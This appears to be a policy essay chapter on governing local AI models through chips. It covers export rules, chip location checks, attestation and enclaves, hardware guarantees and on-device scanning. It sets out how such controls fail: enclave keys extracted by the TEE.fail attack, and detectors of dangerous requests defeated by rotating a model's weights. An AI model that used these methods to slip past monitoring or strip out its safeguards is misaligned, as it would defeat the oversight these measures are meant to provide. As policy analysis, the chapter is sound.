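Once a model is on someone's disk, the only thing left to control is the machine that runs it. Governments can restrict data-centre chips, which limits who can train a large open model or serve it to others, or they can try to build rules into the computers people own. So far the law has dealt almost entirely with data centres.

### Chips that train and serve large models

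The United States already required a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Chinese companies. In May 2026 it confirmed that the requirement covers their foreign subsidiaries, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). But Chinese developers could still rent the same chips from foreign data centres. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department tried to close this gap. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that will provide significant computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Officials will decide applications case by case.

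"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in the values it processes. Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip rates about 15,800, so reaching the threshold would take about 760 H100s or more than 2,000 RTX 4090 gaming cards, in one data centre or several linked ones.

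The rule also applies when a data centre takes on a Chinese customer after buying its chips. Operators that already serve such customers have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence. BIS exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social networks. It also adds a separate licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. The same document formally repeals the Biden administration's rule on model weights.

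Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Suppose its models are three months behind the frontier at release and the frontier moves steadily. Its newest model would then be six months behind on average with six months between releases, and nine months behind with a year between them. The lag would grow more if each new model also started further behind, but other developers' releases could fill some of the gap. Moonshot may also keep some access, since BIS can grant licences.

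Z.ai has missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion weights. One source told The Business Times that the delay was partly because American companies had succeeded in stopping others from training on their models' answers, and that the chip rule could push the release into 2027. Z.ai did release GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion weights, and said a new design let it match models three or four times as large. At 4 bits, GLM-5.5 would need about 1,500 GB, while GLM-5.4 needs 375 GB and fits on a 512 GB desktop. If Z.ai's claim is true, the chip shortage may give developers who can't train enormous models more reason to make ones that people can run at home.

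American policy has also changed direction more than once. In January 2026 the Commerce Department made it easier to sell China some chips, including Nvidia's H200, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains. A defence bill released on 8 December would ban exports of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to China for 18 months, according to a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*. The bill would also write a licence requirement for remote access into law.

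None of this has much effect on someone who rents a few chips to run GLM-5.3. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) discusses a proposal that cloud companies verify their customers' identities, as banks do. This is fairly easy when a few large customers rent thousands of chips to train models, but harder when software sends millions of small requests to models that are already running.

### Finding out where a chip is

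Export rules also depend on chips staying where the buyer said they would. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to have a way to check this. The version that a House committee passed in March 2026, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be software, hardware or periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, points out that owners could move smuggled chips before a scheduled inspection.

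A ping-based location check would be harder to fool. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds of the request, the chip can't be more than 1,000 km away. The owner can delay the reply, which makes the chip look farther away, but can't speed up the signal. Dorsey (2026) says in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* that people have demonstrated the method on H100s.

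The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents Nvidia and other chip companies, called the proposed chip tracking "potentially infeasible" in March. But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia staff told him they could track the chips. Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment. The December defence bill contains tracking requirements, but the House had not yet voted on it when Shepardson and Freifeld wrote about it.

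A location check can't reveal which model a chip is running. Foster wants to go further next year with a bill requiring a licence to operate an advanced graphics chip. The system would verify the licence before the chip could connect. The Chip Security Act deliberately avoids this. *The Chip Security Act*, from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the Act, says the Act forbids any requirement for backdoors or kill switches.

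### What a machine can prove about itself

To enforce rules on a private computer, somebody would first need to know what software it is running. A method called remote attestation can establish this:

1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into a protected part of the chip and publishes a certificate that lets others check its signatures.
2. As the computer starts, each program takes a fingerprint of the next one before running it. The chip records these fingerprints in a place that software can add to but not rewrite.
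3. A server sends the computer a random number, so that the computer can't reuse an old answer.
4. The chip signs the random number and the fingerprints together.
5. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software.

Some online games and banking apps already won't run on devices that fail attestation checks. But attestation only gives a server evidence to use in making a decision. Someone who runs a downloaded model offline needs nothing from a server, so they can ignore attestation.

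With signed software, the device itself determines what can run. The chip checks the manufacturer's signature on the first program it loads, that program checks the next, and anything without a valid signature doesn't run. iPhones and games consoles work this way. On most PCs, the owner can turn the check off or add their own keys, and many people do so to run other operating systems.

Even a strict version would have trouble with language models, because weights are data, not programs. A signed program can open an unapproved model just as a signed video player can open a pirated film. Web browsers, for example, can already run small language models on a computer's graphics chip. To block unapproved models reliably, a PC would have to control which programs its owner can write and which files those programs can open.

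A developer could also publish encrypted weights that only an enclave can use. An enclave is a walled-off part of the processor whose memory other programs can't read. It would prove to the developer's server, by attestation, that it was genuine and running the developer's software. The server would then send the decryption key, encrypted so that no other machine could use it. The enclave would decrypt the weights, run the model and release only the answers.

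This could enforce far more than a licence can. The owner couldn't train away the refusals or remove a filter inside the enclave, and if the key expired every month, the developer could withdraw the model. Prompts could still stay on the machine, so a hospital could keep patients' records to itself while following the developer's rules. Neither a hosted model nor ordinary open weights can guarantee both. However, the weights would no longer be open, so nobody outside the company could inspect or adapt them, and anyone who needed to work offline for long periods would lose access.

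Encryption also has to hold on every machine, because one person who extracts the weights can publish them for everyone. In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that uses less than $1,000 of equipment attached between processor and memory. They extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves and undermined attestation for Nvidia's data-centre chips. Intel and AMD don't promise that enclaves will withstand such physical attacks. Data centres can use guards to limit physical access, but encryption on a home computer has to withstand an owner who can take the machine apart.

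Ansari estimates that attestation inside an enclave is two to three years away for commercial AI services, and that product decisions are a bigger obstacle than missing technology. Nvidia documents the necessary features for the H100 and B200, both data-centre chips. Even if home machines gained these features, encryption would protect only models whose developers chose to use it, and unencrypted copies of GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are already circulating.

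### Why a chip can't recognise a forbidden request

A simpler idea is to have the graphics chip detect misuse and stop, but detection is hard because the chip just multiplies tables of numbers. In each layer of a model, it multiplies a table of weights, W, by a list of numbers, x, that represents the text so far. The weights are the same for everyone, and only x changes with the request. Writing an exploit therefore takes multiplications of the same sizes, in the same order, as writing a patch. Ethereum mining was easier for Nvidia's limiter to detect because it used one distinctive calculation.

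The chip could look at the numbers in x as well, but what they mean depends on the model, and the owner can change the model. For any invertible matrix R,

(WR⁻¹)(Rx) = Wx

The owner can therefore store WR⁻¹ in place of W and adjust the previous layer so that it produces Rx. The model gives the same answers, but the chip processes different numbers throughout. Some quantisation tools already rotate a model's numbers this way to make them easier to compress. A detector trained to recognise dangerous requests from the numbers inside the original GLM-5.3 could fail on such a copy, even if the owner only wanted to save memory.

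A chip can still measure a few broad things, such as a model's size and how long it runs. In a mixture-of-experts model, it could also record which groups of weights each request uses. Ansari thinks such logs could separate types of work, such as coding and recalling facts, but an exploit and a patch would both look like coding. Limits based on computation would also go out of date as better methods reduce the computation needed for a given ability.

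Ansari examines 20 ways to monitor, verify or control models while they run. Fifteen rely on technology that large providers already use. Ansari rates 13 of the 20 adequate against users with few resources, but none adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Most of the 20 need the cooperation of whoever operates the servers, and a person running a model at home is both operator and user. Ansari writes that a model on a private, unsupervised machine "has no shared monitoring substrate at all", meaning that there is no common point through which everyone's requests pass. Ansari bases this conclusion on how local models work, not on tests of home computers, but it is hard to see how it could be wrong. As a fallback, Ansari proposes governing the chips.

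### Guarantees designed for data centres

The best-known proposal for rules inside the hardware is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, which James Petrie, Onni Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple described in 2025. It would put a second processor next to each AI chip to check the instructions and data going in and out. A sealed enclosure would surround both, and the device would erase its keys or disable itself if somebody tried to open it. The design would be open-source so that governments that don't trust each other could inspect it. The rules could change without new hardware.

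Petrie and colleagues had data-centre accelerators in mind. They want companies and governments to be able to prove, without revealing their secrets, that they have kept a training run below an agreed limit, for example. Data-centre accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, so a second processor adds relatively little to the price, and they sit in large buildings that inspectors can visit. Gaming PCs are much cheaper, and their owners open them to clean the fans or replace a part.

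A home version could at most check that a machine was running an approved model with an approved filter. It couldn't determine whether a person requesting an exploit owned the target server. Somebody would also have to maintain the list of approved models, and a hobbyist's fine-tune for a minority language would need permission to run. This would change personal computing much more than a limit on training runs in data centres would.

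### How long old machines would remain

Suppose manufacturers solved all these problems and every new computer carried the control. If people replace a fraction r of their machines each year, the share with the control after t years is

1 − (1 − r)ᵗ

| Machines replaced each year | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
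| 15% | 15% | 39% | 56% | 80% |
| 25% | 25% | 58% | 76% | 94% |

If 15% of machines were replaced each year, 56% would carry the control after five years. This assumes that a new machine is as likely to be replaced as an old one. If people always replaced their oldest machine first, the figure would be 75%. Both estimates count from the date the new machines go on sale. If designing them took three years after a law passed, the share five years after the law would be 28% rather than 56%.

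Those averages probably overstate the control's reach among the people who matter most. Someone who wanted to avoid it could keep an old computer or buy one second-hand, and a deadline would encourage people to stock up. Old machines also become more useful as small models improve, and a new control would not stop that. A group could also combine several old machines to run a model too large for any single machine.

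Like the old encryption controls, partial coverage would mostly affect casual users. Someone planning a serious attack could easily afford a used graphics card.

### Scanning on the device

A home machine would have to read a request to judge its content, and Apple's experience shows how people may react to that. In August 2021 Apple announced that American iPhones would check photos against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to iCloud. The phone would reduce each photo to a fingerprint that stayed the same if the photo was resized, then send an encrypted record of the comparison along with the photo. Apple could read the records only once an account had about 30 matches. Its staff would then review them and report confirmed cases to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children.

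Apple estimated the chance of wrongly flagging an account at less than one in a trillion per year. Security researchers and civil liberties groups objected that governments could demand additions to the list, such as political images, and that users could not check what was on it. Within two weeks of the announcement, people had extracted a version of the fingerprinting program from Apple's software and made two different images with the same fingerprint. Apple said this wasn't the final version and that a second check on its servers would catch such errors. It paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022. Its privacy director later wrote that scanning for one kind of content could open the way to mass surveillance.

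Apple had chosen a comparatively easy case. It was looking for copies of known images, few people defended the material, and anyone could avoid the scan by not using iCloud for photos. A scanner for local language models would have to interpret new text on the device, including notes and questions that people never meant to send anywhere.

It would also raise many more false alarms. Suppose people sent a billion requests a day to local models and one in 100,000 was criminal. A filter that caught 95% of those and wrongly flagged only 0.1% of the rest would produce 9,500 correct alerts and about a million false ones. These rates are invented, but any rare offence creates the same problem. Apple could wait for 30 matches, but a single working exploit may be enough to do damage. Ansari notes that monitoring individual requests raises more serious privacy problems than monitoring training runs.

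A reporting system would create security risks. An attacker who controlled it could read private prompts or plant evidence, and one who controlled a remote shutdown could disable many computers at once. The database of keys behind the Clipper chip would have been a similarly attractive target. Nvidia opposes backdoors and kill switches in its chips for related reasons, though it also has sales to protect.

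A device can block something without reporting it, which avoids part of this danger. Apple already offers a feature that blurs nude images on children's devices without telling Apple what it found. In December 2025 the British government said it wanted to make it impossible for children to take, share or view nude images, and urged technology companies to build detection into their devices. An amendment proposed in the House of Lords went further and would require "tamper-proof" software on phones and tablets to prevent people from recording, sending or viewing child sexual abuse material.

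Blocking at the camera or screen has an advantage against local models because it works on the picture itself, regardless of which generator made it or whether someone removed the generator's safeguards. But the software has to distinguish abuse from family photos and medical images. On a locked phone, such a block might stop a teenager from making a fake nude of a classmate. The Lords amendment covered phones and tablets, so it would not have applied to an adult who generates abuse images on a gaming PC.
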